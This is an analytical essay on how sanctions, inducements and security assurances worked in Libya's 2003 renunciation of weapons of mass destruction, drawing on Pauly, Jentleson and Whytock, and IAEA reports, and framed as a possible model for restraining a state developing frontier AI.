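# Sanctions and inducements in Libya's 2003 disarmament and Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, and whether the same bargain could restrain a state building frontier AI

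## How threats, sanctions and offers are meant to work together

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and let international inspectors in. In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. Both governments had spent years under economic sanctions, and both made their concessions in talks that also offered an end to those sanctions, a return to ordinary trade and some assurance about their security. Both bargains later went badly for the state that had made the concessions. In 2011 American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, and in 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement.

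One lesson people draw from the two cases is that sanctions work only when combined with inducements, which are benefits offered in return for compliance. If that is right, it also matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would need a way to deal with a state that kept building it, and combining sanctions with offers is an obvious candidate. But this causal claim rests on only two cases, and testing it requires more precise terms than "carrots and sticks".

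### Penalties, offers and promises

Coercive diplomacy is the attempt to get a state to stop or undo something through threats and limited penalties, short of full-scale war. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2006), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock follow fellow political scientist Robert Art in counting coercive diplomacy as a failure if it takes a war to get the result, even when the coercer gets everything it wanted.

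Sanctions are the usual penalty. *Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase 2023), a guide for the US Congress, lists the main American forms, including freezing property, blocking imports and exports, and shutting the target out of the US financial system. Primary sanctions bind American people and companies, and foreigners whose dealings touch the United States, for example because a dollar payment passes through a New York bank. They do little to a target that can trade with everyone else, so secondary sanctions threaten foreign firms and banks whose business with the target has no American link and may be legal at home. Such a firm must choose between the American market and the sanctioned one. The United States first made significant use of secondary sanctions in 2010, against Iran, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A 1996 law aimed at both Iran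 and Libya had already authorized them. European governments object to secondary sanctions, but European banks mostly comply because they need access to dollars.

An inducement gives the target something new, such as investment, technology or diplomatic recognition. Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that lifting sanctions, which many writers also call an inducement, only ends a punishment. Any threat to punish a target unless it complies implies a promise not to punish it if it does. Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance, and the target has to believe it as well as the threat.

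Much of the argument about Libya and Iran depends on whether sanctions relief counts as an inducement. If it does, the claim that sanctions work only alongside inducements is close to a truism, since a government has little reason to give way to a penalty that will continue regardless. If relief is merely the end of a punishment, the claim is much stronger, because it means that the target needed some further benefit and would have held out without it.

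The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the difference between an inducement and a coercive assurance. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of Pauly's book, the American threat is an invasion of Cuba, the inducement is the secret offer to withdraw US missiles from Turkey, and the coercive assurance is the pledge not to invade if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Pauly thinks the pledge mattered more than the offer, but acknowledges that this is a minority view. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to settle without the offer.

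A security assurance differs in promising that nobody will attack a state or overthrow its government. It can cover dangers unrelated to the demand being made. Where the threatened penalty is itself an attack, as in Cuba, a promise to withhold the penalty is also a security assurance. Jeffrey Knopf, in a definition that Bowen and Lentini quote, uses the term broadly enough to include promises of protection, but diplomats call those guarantees. The former diplomat Steven Pifer explained at Brookings (2014) that Americans take a guarantee to mean a commitment of military force, of the kind NATO members, South Korea and Japan have. Ukraine asked for guarantees when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in 1994. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, recounts that Ukraine got assurances because the United States and Britain did not want to promise to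 fight. The memorandum obliged neither country to send troops when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in full in 2022.

### How often coercion succeeds

Threats and sanctions have usually failed. In the counts Pauly collects, American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers chose and scored their cases. Across all countries, coercers with a larger military budget than their target got what they demanded in 36 percent of cases. In the studies of sanctions alone that Collins-Chase cites, the success rate was 22 to 34 percent.

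These figures overrepresent stubborn targets, because cases where the target gave in before anyone openly made a threat tend to go unrecorded. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that coercion depends mainly on strength, since the coercer was far stronger than the target in most of these cases.

Nuclear programmes look like an exception. Pauly finds 21 attempts to stop one by economic or military threats, and some concession in 15 of them, or 71 percent. The scoring is generous because it counts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one, so Iran appears as a success both for 2003 to 2005 and for 2015 to 2018. Even so, the rate is surprisingly high given that the target is being asked to give up a weapon, often by its enemies. The figure is not evidence for any theory of why coercion works, and Pauly does not present it as such.

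### The balance of costs and benefits

Jentleson and Whytock argue that a coercer's strategy is most likely to succeed when the penalties it can impose for refusal and the benefits it can offer for compliance together outweigh what the target gains by refusing and loses by complying. They argue that meeting this condition depends on three criteria.

Proportionality is the fit between what the coercer demands and the means it uses. Coercive diplomacy uses limited means by definition, so its aims must be limited too. The most important distinction is between demanding a change of policy and demanding a change of regime. A government may give up a weapons programme but is very unlikely to give up power, so a coercer that seems to want both makes it harder for the government to agree to give up the programme.

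Reciprocity is a shared understanding that the benefits the coercer offers and the concessions the target makes depend on each other. If the coercer offers too little too late, the target doubts that its concessions will earn anything, but if it offers too much too early, the target can take the benefits and keep the programme.

Coercive credibility means that the target believes refusal will have consequences. Military or economic superiority does not supply this by itself.

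Whether outside pressure works also depends on politics inside the target state. Rulers want to stay in power, and outside pressure sometimes helps them do so by giving them a foreign enemy to blame. Business, military and political elites may pass the pressure on to the ruler or block it. Even severe sanctions can therefore achieve little if they impoverish the population but don't hurt anyone the ruler depends on.

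### The assurance dilemma

Pauly adds that a target may refuse to comply even when it fully believes a threat, because it expects to be punished either way. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to strengthen that expectation, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Troops on a border show resolve, but they also look like preparations for an invasion. Sanctions written into law are more convincing because a president can't drop them at will, but that makes them harder to lift. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's power to remove sanctions on Russia. A coercer's strength also makes its threats more believable, but it leaves less to stop the coercer from punishing a state that has already complied.

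Pauly traces the target's fear to three sources, apart from plain bad faith, and pairs each with a remedy.

The coercer may enforce several demands with the same penalty. In the 1980s, South Africa's apartheid government refused to submit all its nuclear facilities to inspection. The internal documents Pauly uses suggest that its leaders expected the sanctions to continue for as long as apartheid did, so a nuclear concession would not end them. The remedy is to give each demand its own penalty, which the coercer can lift separately. The Reagan administration tried to do this until Congress passed sweeping anti-apartheid sanctions.

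A target may also face several coercers, and a deal with one may not restrain the others. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, and agreed to let it leave. His Native allies, who had come for plunder and had no part in the terms, attacked the retreating column. A modern target has similar worries that legislatures, allied governments or the next president won't honor a deal. Pauly proposes winning over such spoilers, compensating them or keeping them out of the talks.

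Finally, a state that makes a concession, such as opening a secret laboratory, may reveal more than its accusers knew and so provoke new demands. The coercer can address this by showing the target that it already knows the secret. In August 1977 the United States offered South Africa photographs of a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and within days South Africa went from denials to a pledge not to test. But sharing such knowledge may achieve little. South Africa's leaders did not intend to keep their pledges and went on to build six bombs.

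I would not read the theory as saying that a target needs certainty, and neither does Pauly, for whom every concession is a gamble.

A target will accept more risk to escape a heavier threatened penalty. According to Pauly, Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under threat alone, though only partially. Nobody had tried to assure it that complying would spare it punishment.

### A simple model

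One line of algebra can express both accounts. The formula is an illustration that comes from neither work, and its numbers don't represent real sanctions.

Suppose a state must decide whether to give up something worth V. If it refuses, it keeps V but suffers a penalty S with probability q_d, so refusal is worth V − q_d·S. If it complies, it loses V, may suffer the penalty anyway with probability q_c, and receives an inducement R with probability r, so compliance is worth rR − q_c·S. It complies when compliance is worth more, which rearranges to:

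**(q_d − q_c)S + rR > V**

In every row below, V is 6 and q_d is 0.9.

| Situation | S | q_c | R | r | Left side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions alone | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 4 | Refuses |
| Add a fairly credible inducement | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 7 | Complies |
| Same inducement, little believed | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | Refuses |
| Double the penalty, weaker assurance, no inducement | 20 | 0.7 | 0 | – | 4 | Refuses |

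The last row illustrates the assurance dilemma. Had q_c stayed at 0.5, doubling the penalty would have brought the left side to 8 and the state would have complied, but the rise in q_c cancels the whole effect of the doubling. If q_c equals q_d, the penalty does not affect the decision, however large it is. Saddam Hussein described something close to this when he told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

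In the model, an inducement is not always necessary. If q_c in the first row is cut to 0.2, the left side is 7 even when the only thing offered is an end to the penalty. An inducement is one way to make the left side exceed V, and better assurance is another. Determining which of them worked in Libya and Iran requires historical evidence.

The terms are also not independent. A target that doubts a government's promise to lift sanctions will probably doubt its promise of investment too, so r tends to fall as q_c rises. The political scientist Todd Sechser recommends side payments to weak targets, but Pauly makes the related objection that bribes do not remove the target's suspicion. A benefit that arrives early, or from a third country, may avoid this problem.

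The formula also doesn't distinguish between a coercer that never lifts sanctions and one that lifts them but reimposes them years later. Pauly expects targets to worry mainly about the first, which would help explain why a state might accept a bargain it knows may not last.

### What the two states had to give up

The technology determined how large V was and how anyone could check compliance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Operators usually enrich uranium by turning it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it at very high speed in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very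 little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done much of the work of making bomb material, which shaped the limits Iran accepted in 2015. Libya was much further from a weapon because it struggled to make the equipment it had bought work. Iran had learned to enrich uranium on a large scale, so it had more to give up and more to bargain with than Libya did.

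Libya and Iran were both parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran has always cited that right to defend its enrichment programme, while its critics have pointed to those promises.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a state's records with the nuclear material present, and use seals and cameras to detect diversion between visits. This works well for sites the state has declared, but it worked badly in Iraq, which pursued a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities until the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a voluntary supplement, the Additional Protocol. States that join it must declare more and give inspectors wider access,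 including to places where they suspect undeclared work.

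## Libya from isolation to disarmament, 1986 to 2006

Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union made that a condition of selling it a research reactor. Qaddafi, who had seized power in 1969, was already trying to get a bomb. He asked China to sell him one in 1970 and later tried Pakistan and India, but all three refused. In the 1970s Libya gave Pakistan's nuclear programme between $100 million and $500 million, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's book. Libya seems to have got little for the money except training for some of its staff.

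### American sanctions and the 1986 air strikes

The United States first imposed sanctions over Libya's support for terrorism and did not explicitly link them to nuclear weapons. It put Libya on its first list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1979, then banned imports of Libyan crude oil in 1982 and of refined products in 1985. In January 1986 it froze Libyan assets and made the sanctions comprehensive. Libya sold its oil elsewhere, and Italy's share of that oil rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987.

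On 5 April 1986 Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, killing three people. Ten days later American aircraft bombed military sites, terrorist camps and Qaddafi's family compound. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the Reagan administration wanted to remove Qaddafi, although its official aim was to change Libya's policies. Qaddafi also believed that it wanted to remove him.

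The strikes failed to coerce Libya. American planners had hoped for a coup, but the bombing strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals, and Libya carried out further terrorist attacks. Qaddafi had started the nuclear programme for prestige and to match Israel, and the bombing gave him a new reason to want a nuclear weapon, which was to deter the United States. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York.

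### Lockerbie and the UN sanctions

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board, 189 of them Americans, and 11 on the ground. Nine months later another bomb killed 171 people on a French airliner over Niger. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie attack. They demanded that Libya hand the men over, accept responsibility for their actions, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and end its support for terrorism, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

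When Libya did not comply, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on 31 March 1992 through Resolution 748, by ten votes to none with five abstentions. The resolution banned flights to and from Libya and the sale of aircraft, aircraft parts and arms. It also required governments to withdraw their military advisers and reduce the number of Libyan diplomats they hosted. Resolution 883, of 11 November 1993, froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned the sale of certain oil and gas equipment.

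Neither resolution stopped Libya from selling oil, its main source of income. The trade journal MEES noted in *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) that the new measures did not directly obstruct exports. A few weeks later, MEES expected the equipment ban to reduce production capacity gradually.

Early in 1992, Libya informally approached the United States through two Americans, the former official William Rogers and the former senator Gary Hart, and appeared flexible on both Lockerbie and weapons. The State Department refused to talk until Libya handed over the suspects. Libyan officials later told the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whose interviews Pauly uses, that the refusal had convinced them they would gain nothing by giving up the nuclear programme. These officials had a reason to present Libya as willing to compromise, but their recollections fit Libya's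 revival of the programme in 1995.

The families of the Lockerbie victims had become a powerful lobby in Washington, and their campaigning led Congress to pass the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act in 1996. The act's secondary sanctions on foreign companies that invested in Libya angered European governments, whose cooperation had made the UN sanctions possible.

### How much the sanctions hurt

Libya's economy did poorly in the 1990s. Jentleson and Whytock report that GDP fell by 30 percent in 1993 and that growth averaged less than 1 percent a year from 1992 to 1998. Unemployment reached 30 percent, and inflation peaked at 50 percent in 1994.

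The sanctions' contribution to this is disputed. Jentleson and Whytock also blame low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement, and do not estimate the sanctions' share. The asset freeze and equipment ban took effect only on 1 December 1993, so they can hardly explain the worst figure, that year's collapse. Oil prices had a large effect later in the decade. Annual oil revenue fell below $6 billion in 1998, when a barrel cost about $12, and averaged almost $12 billion from 2000 to 2003, although the American sanctions were still in force.

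Sanctions did their clearest damage to the oil industry. American companies had built much of it, and it needed American parts. The head of Libya's National Oil Corporation complained in 1999 that the Americans knew the equipment and had put "every item on the sanctions list". By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. So even when high prices brought in plenty of money, Libya had reason to want American companies back.

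### The Lockerbie handover and the secret talks

By 1997 support for the UN sanctions was weakening. The Arab League and the Organization of African Unity wanted them lifted, and Russia and Nelson Mandela, South Africa's president, backed a compromise over the trial. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, later wrote that she and her British counterpart began looking for alternatives as the sanctions became harder to maintain. In August 1998 their governments proposed a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, similar to the trial in a neutral country that Qaddafi had offered in 1992. The Security Council agreed to suspend its sanctions as soon as the suspects arrived.

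Qaddafi worried that the trial would be used to bring him down. In February 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him in a letter that Britain and the United States would not use the two suspects to undermine his government. The suspects arrived for trial on 5 April, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. The American sanctions stayed in place, and the United States now tied them to Libya's weapons. Pauly recommends separating demands in this way when a coercer has several, and here it let Libya settle Lockerbie and get the UN sanctions suspended without settling everything else.

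Secret talks between the United States, Britain and Libya began in May 1999. Martin Indyk of the State Department led the American side, and Musa Kusa, an intelligence official close to Qaddafi, led the Libyans. Indyk later wrote that at the first meeting Libya offered to end its weapons programmes. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections.

The Americans put off discussing weapons because the Lockerbie families insisted that Libya meet the demands over the bombing first, and because American intelligence did not consider the weapons an urgent threat. The CIA described the nuclear programme at the time as "nascent and still rudimentary". In 2000 the United States suspended the talks because it feared they would leak during the presidential election.

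Indyk had a reason to favor this account, since he was arguing in 2004 that Libya's disarmament had not required a war in Iraq. Whatever Libya was offering, it was still buying nuclear supplies on the black market, and in September 2000 it received two advanced centrifuges and its first uranium hexafluoride.

The talks resumed in October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks. William Burns, who now led the American side, repeated that US sanctions would end only if Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons. At about the same time, Libya agreed to pay the network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant.

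In August 2003 Libya settled the Lockerbie case by accepting responsibility in civil law and agreeing to pay the families $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each of the 270 people killed. The following month the Security Council permanently lifted the sanctions it had suspended.

### From the March 2003 approach to the announcement

The weapons talks had meanwhile moved to a different channel. In March 2003 Kusa and one of Qaddafi's sons, Saif al-Islam, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons, and asked the British to bring in the Americans. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), William Tobey, who had served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructs what followed from interviews with nine former officials. His account is detailed but told almost entirely from the American and British side.

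Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the job to their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of Britain's MI6 met the Libyans in Europe in April, May and August and made almost no progress. Libya wanted a sign of good faith first, but Kappes had instructions to offer nothing until the United States could verify that the programmes were gone. In early September Qaddafi received both men in Tripoli, in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. After nearly fifteen minutes of abuse, he said he wanted to "clean the file". He rejected inspections but thought that "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

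Very few people knew about the talks. The secretaries of state and defence did not know at first, and Bush's officials kept John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line arms control chief, out until the end. The United States did not tell Israel. Pauly argues that this secrecy reassured Libya by excluding people who might have wrecked a deal.

In early October the two governments used intelligence from inside the Khan network to stop the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya. At the Italian port of Taranto, officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts that the ship's papers listed as used machine parts. Some American officials credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new arrangement among governments for intercepting such cargoes, but George Tenet, the CIA director, wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the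 two governments would have stopped the ship anyway, but that the initiative made this easier because Germany and Italy had joined.

Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but Allen told the Libyans about it privately on 7 October. They agreed to let experts in. Saif later said that the discreet handling had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

During the first visit, from 19 to 29 October, the Libyans gave useful information about missiles and chemical weapons but were evasive about the nuclear programme. On 20 November, at a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of the Libyan programme. He also brought a letter from Bush expressing a wish for friendship. During the second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, handed over warhead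 designs and acknowledged 25 tons of mustard gas.

On 16 December officials met in London to agree on a public statement. The Libyans wanted to begin with lifting sanctions, and their draft did not mention that Libya possessed banned weapons. They accepted specific commitments only after six hours. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein three days earlier, and Qaddafi was now hesitating. In a phone call with Blair, which Tobey dates to 18 December, he said he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington. He also feared that the United States would attack once he admitted to having the programmes. Blair replied that if Qaddafi was clear about having them and giving them up, both governments would respond positively.

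Libya's foreign minister read out the statement the next day, and Qaddafi endorsed it in one written sentence. Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical programmes, accept inspections and destroy missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres. A political argument began almost at once over whether the Iraq war, the sanctions or the diplomacy had persuaded Qaddafi.

### What Libya had actually bought

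Inspection reports give the fullest description of the nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when he offered centrifuge technology and Libya decided it lacked the people and industry to use it. Their first deal, in 1991, brought drawings and some components. Libya said the 1992 UN sanctions prevented the rest from arriving, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the agency they had received some of it.

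Libya went back to Khan in 1995. He supplied two types of centrifuge, which the IAEA calls L-1 and L-2. Both came from Pakistani designs, and the L-2 was more advanced. The table shows Libya's progress in each part of the work by the end of 2003.

| Part of the work | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | 2,263 tonnes, bought from Niger | – |
| Converting it to uranium hexafluoride | A modular plant, partly assembled and never run with uranium | The equipment for making hexafluoride |
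| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes, bought through the network | The rest of the 20 tonnes it had discussed buying |
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete, and parts for 200 more | Rotors and magnets for the 200 |
| L-2 centrifuges | 2 complete, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | Rotating parts for the 10,000 |
| Weapon design | Documents received in 2001 or 2002 | The ability to design or make the components |

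By October 2000, Libya had successfully run a single L-1 centrifuge. It then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but took them down in April 2002 to move them to a safer place. The IAEA found that none was complete by then, though Pauly counts the smallest as operational. Libya ran two more successful high-speed tests later that year. It said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge, and it had produced no enriched uranium.

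The L-2 centrifuge parts were still in unopened boxes when inspectors saw them in January 2004. They could not enrich uranium because they did not include rotors, the parts that spin, which are among the hardest to make.

Libya also lacked enough uranium hexafluoride for a bomb. Its two tonnes contained about 1,350 kilograms of natural uranium, of which only 0.7 percent, or less than 10 kilograms, was uranium-235. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms. Even if every centrifuge had worked, Libya would have had to buy more hexafluoride or learn to make it.

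American intelligence estimated that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, though officials later thought this overestimated Libya's progress. Libya's leaders also believed they were only a few years away. The IAEA's findings make that look very optimistic, but they don't show that the programme was worthless. Khan had agreed to supply almost everything, including installation and training, and nobody can know how far Libya would have got if the deliveries had continued.

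Libya said it had never acted on the weapon documents or even checked whether they were any good. Inspectors found this "surprising" in a country spending so much on enrichment, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Libya also said it had never had any other weapon documents, which the inspectors considered practically impossible to prove or disprove. They visited universities, factories and missile sites and found no sign of weapons work.

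### Removing the equipment and checking the story

On the evening of 25 January 2004, an American C-17 transport aircraft landed at a former American air base near Tripoli (Tobey, 2014, *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*). The first shipment to the United States contained the uranium hexafluoride, key centrifuge parts, missile guidance sets and the weapon documents. In March a ship carried the bulkier material, including the remaining centrifuge parts, long-range Scud missiles and 38 tons of the special steel used to make rotors. Russia agreed to take back the highly enriched fuel from the research reactor.

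The United States and Britain did the packing and shipping. The IAEA inventoried and sealed the sensitive nuclear items, which stayed under seal after leaving Libya (IAEA 2004). The work depended heavily on Libyan cooperation. In Tobey's account, Donald Mahley, the American who ran the operation in Libya, said that when his team asked to see a place, the Libyans took them there, usually quickly. He contrasted this with the UN's experience in Iraq.

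Removing Libya's equipment was simpler than establishing that it had no more. On 29 December 2003 Libya had given the IAEA a four-page history of more than twenty years of secret work, with few supporting documents. Inspectors then checked this account against other evidence. To check the ore concentrate, the IAEA counted all 6,367 drums, measured the radiation from 160 chosen at random, and weighed and sampled another 23. The count and weights matched Libya's declaration, and laboratory tests later confirmed the contents.

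Some of the centrifuge equipment carried traces of highly enriched uranium, which could have meant that Libya had enriched uranium after all. Libya said the traces had come with the equipment. In 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

The history still had gaps. IAEA inspectors learned only in 2007, from members of the Khan network, that Libya had been dealing with Khan before 1995. Libya supplied the details when asked. The agency closed the outstanding questions in September 2008, but it described several of Libya's claims only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it had found nothing to contradict them but lacked the evidence to confirm them.

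The IAEA's governing board found Libya in breach of its inspection agreement in March 2004. The board reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya's cooperation. The Council then welcomed Libya's decision to disarm. Libya also signed the Additional Protocol in March, having promised in December to act as if the protocol were already in force.

Chemical disarmament went less well. American and British experts supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 empty munitions, but disposing of the chemicals was slow and expensive. Almost a decade later, only about half the stock was gone. Libya had also hidden several hundred munitions filled with mustard gas, which its new government found after Qaddafi's fall in 2011.

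### What Libya received, and when

Bush had told his negotiators to promise only that Libya could rejoin "the community of nations" once it had verifiably disarmed. Libya therefore made each large concession before receiving the corresponding benefit.

| Date | Benefit | What Libya had done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Suspension of UN sanctions | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects |
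| September 2003 | Permanent end of UN sanctions | Agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families |
| February 2004 | End of the US travel ban; a small US diplomatic office in Tripoli | Allowed the first removals by air |
| April 2004 | First easing of US economic sanctions | Allowed the removals by sea and signed the Additional Protocol |
| June 2004 | Upgrade of the US office to a liaison office | Filed its first declarations under the Protocol |
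| September 2004 | End of most remaining US sanctions | Given up everything it had bought from Khan |
| May 2006 | Full diplomatic relations with the United States | – |
| June 2006 | Removal from the US terrorism list | – |

Pauly dates the main relief from American sanctions to 23 April 2005. That looks like a mistake for 2004, because the White House statements that Jentleson and Whytock cite are from 23 April and 20 September 2004.

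Through September 2004, the United States answered Libya's steps within weeks or months. Full diplomatic relations then took another twenty months. By then Libya had no nuclear equipment left to trade, but the United States still had other complaints. In June 2004, for instance, American officials had disclosed evidence of a 2003 Libyan plot to kill the Saudi crown prince.

The United States removed a barrier to investment in Libya but did not promise a specific sum. Four American oil companies had left assets worth $2 billion there, and the end of sanctions allowed them to return. Kappes believed that Qaddafi also wanted Western education for Libyans, and remembered being shown a modern clinic that was unused because it lacked trained staff.

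### What Libya was told about its security

Libya asked for much more than it got. Early in the 2003 talks, it wanted non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, according to the journalist Gordon Corera, whom Pauly cites. The Americans and British replied that Libya would have to give up its weapons before they guaranteed anything.

The assurances Libya received during the talks were mostly spoken and fairly vague. Burns told the Libyans in 2001 that the United States had no interest in regime change. In October 2003 Qaddafi asked Kappes whether the United States would keep its commitments if he disarmed, and Kappes answered that Bush was a man of his word. On the day of the announcement Bush said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations with the United States". These were coercive assurances, and none committed the United States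 to anything specific if it later changed its mind.

The United States never put a formal security assurance in writing. Britain did on 26 June 2006, two and a half years after the announcement, in a Joint Letter on Peace and Security. Britain and Libya each pledged not to threaten or use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence, and to settle disputes peacefully. The wording closely follows the UN Charter, which already bound both countries. The letter was a security assurance, not a guarantee. Neither Pauly's nor Tobey's account suggests that anyone promised to protect Qaddafi from a foreign attack or a revolt at home.

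## The dispute over why Libya agreed, and what changed in 2011

Libya gave up its nuclear programme for an end to American sanctions and some vague assurances about its security. Whether the case is evidence for inducements or for threats depends on whether Qaddafi agreed because he liked the terms or only because he feared an invasion. The argument over his motives began within days of the announcement, and many who joined it had taken part in the events and had a policy to defend. The Libyan evidence comes mostly from a handful of officials who spoke afterwards. As Pauly notes in *They Will Laugh at Us*, few American documents are open to scholars, and nobody knows what became of Libya's government records after 2011.

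### Fear of an American invasion

In a 2004 election debate, George W. Bush cited Libya as proof that his willingness to use force had changed other governments' behavior. His vice president, Dick Cheney, called Libya's disarmament one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cheney liked to point out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. (It was six.)

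Qaddafi does seem to have been frightened. The journalist Judith Miller's 2006 article *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*, based partly on interviews in Libya, collects much of the evidence. According to an American embassy cable, Qaddafi telephoned Egypt's president in a panic after the 11 September attacks, convinced that the United States would turn on Libya once it had beaten the Taliban. As troops gathered in Kuwait in early 2003, he told the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, that he feared he would be next. According to one diplomat, he said on that call, "Tell them I will do whatever they want." People close to the family told Miller that after American soldiers killed Saddam's two sons in July, Qaddafi's wife demanded that he do more to protect her own sons.

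In coercive diplomacy, the coercer usually makes a demand, sets a deadline and says what will happen if the target refuses. But Stevens (2017), in *The Libyan Debate*, points out that the Bush administration issued no explicit threat, set no deadline and treated Libya's weapons as only moderately urgent. Stevens still thinks coercion worked, because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq carried an implied threat and American officials added veiled ones. Abdul Rahman Shalgham, Libya's foreign minister, remembered a blunter threat. He recalled that in 2001 Bush sent word through Algeria's president that either Qaddafi got rid of his weapons or Bush would destroy them and everything else with them.

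The dates contradict Cheney's version. The Libyans had made their main disclosures by 12 December, the day before Saddam's capture, and after the capture they suggested postponing the announcement. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with Libya's decision.

The invasion of Iraq is harder to dismiss as a reason Libya agreed. Libya approached the British in early March 2003, before the war began, and critics of the fear explanation stress this timing. But the troops were already in place by then, and Qaddafi was telephoning Berlusconi. Libya didn't need to see Saddam fall before it would talk, though it may not have talked without the threat of war.

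A better objection to the fear explanation is that Libya resisted disarmament when it had most reason to be afraid. In the months after 11 September, it agreed to buy a complete enrichment plant from Khan. In April and May 2003, just after American troops had taken Baghdad, its negotiators still refused any verification. Miller reports that Qaddafi lost enthusiasm for a deal later that year as American forces became bogged down in Iraq, which would fit the fear explanation, but the talks had made hardly any progress before then either. Fear could push Qaddafi towards disarmament, but it could also push him towards a bomb, as it had after the 1986 air strikes, so fear alone can't explain why he chose to disarm.

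### The offers of 1999

Several officials who had dealt with Libya before 2003 thought the Iraq war had little to do with its decision. Indyk (2004), in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand*, recalls that Libyan representatives offered to surrender their weapons programmes at secret talks in May 1999. By his account, Libya was in an economic crisis of its own making, sanctions kept it from importing the technology to expand oil production, and Qaddafi wanted to be respectable. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) likewise traces the change to the late 1990s, when decades of sanctions "finally had their impact".

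Flynt Leverett, who was on the State Department's policy planning staff in 2001, writes in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004) that American and British officials gave the Libyans a "script" that year of what to do and say about Lockerbie. If Libya followed it, the two governments would let the UN sanctions end for good. Lifting the separate US sanctions still depended on what Libya did about its weapons. Washington kept its promise on Lockerbie, which gave Libya a reason to believe it would keep the next one.

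*What Ends Nuclear Weapons Programs*, written for The National Interest by another participant in the early talks, goes further. It dates Qaddafi's decision to years before the Iraq war and says the war at most gave the later negotiations "a final nudge".

If Libya had already decided to abandon the bomb, it would hardly have gone on to commit at least $100 million to an enrichment plant. The only specific weapons offers Indyk describes concerned chemical weapons. Pauly concludes that after Washington rebuffed Qaddafi in 1992, he explored better relations while building a weapon in case they failed to materialize. That also seems a better description of 1999 to 2002.

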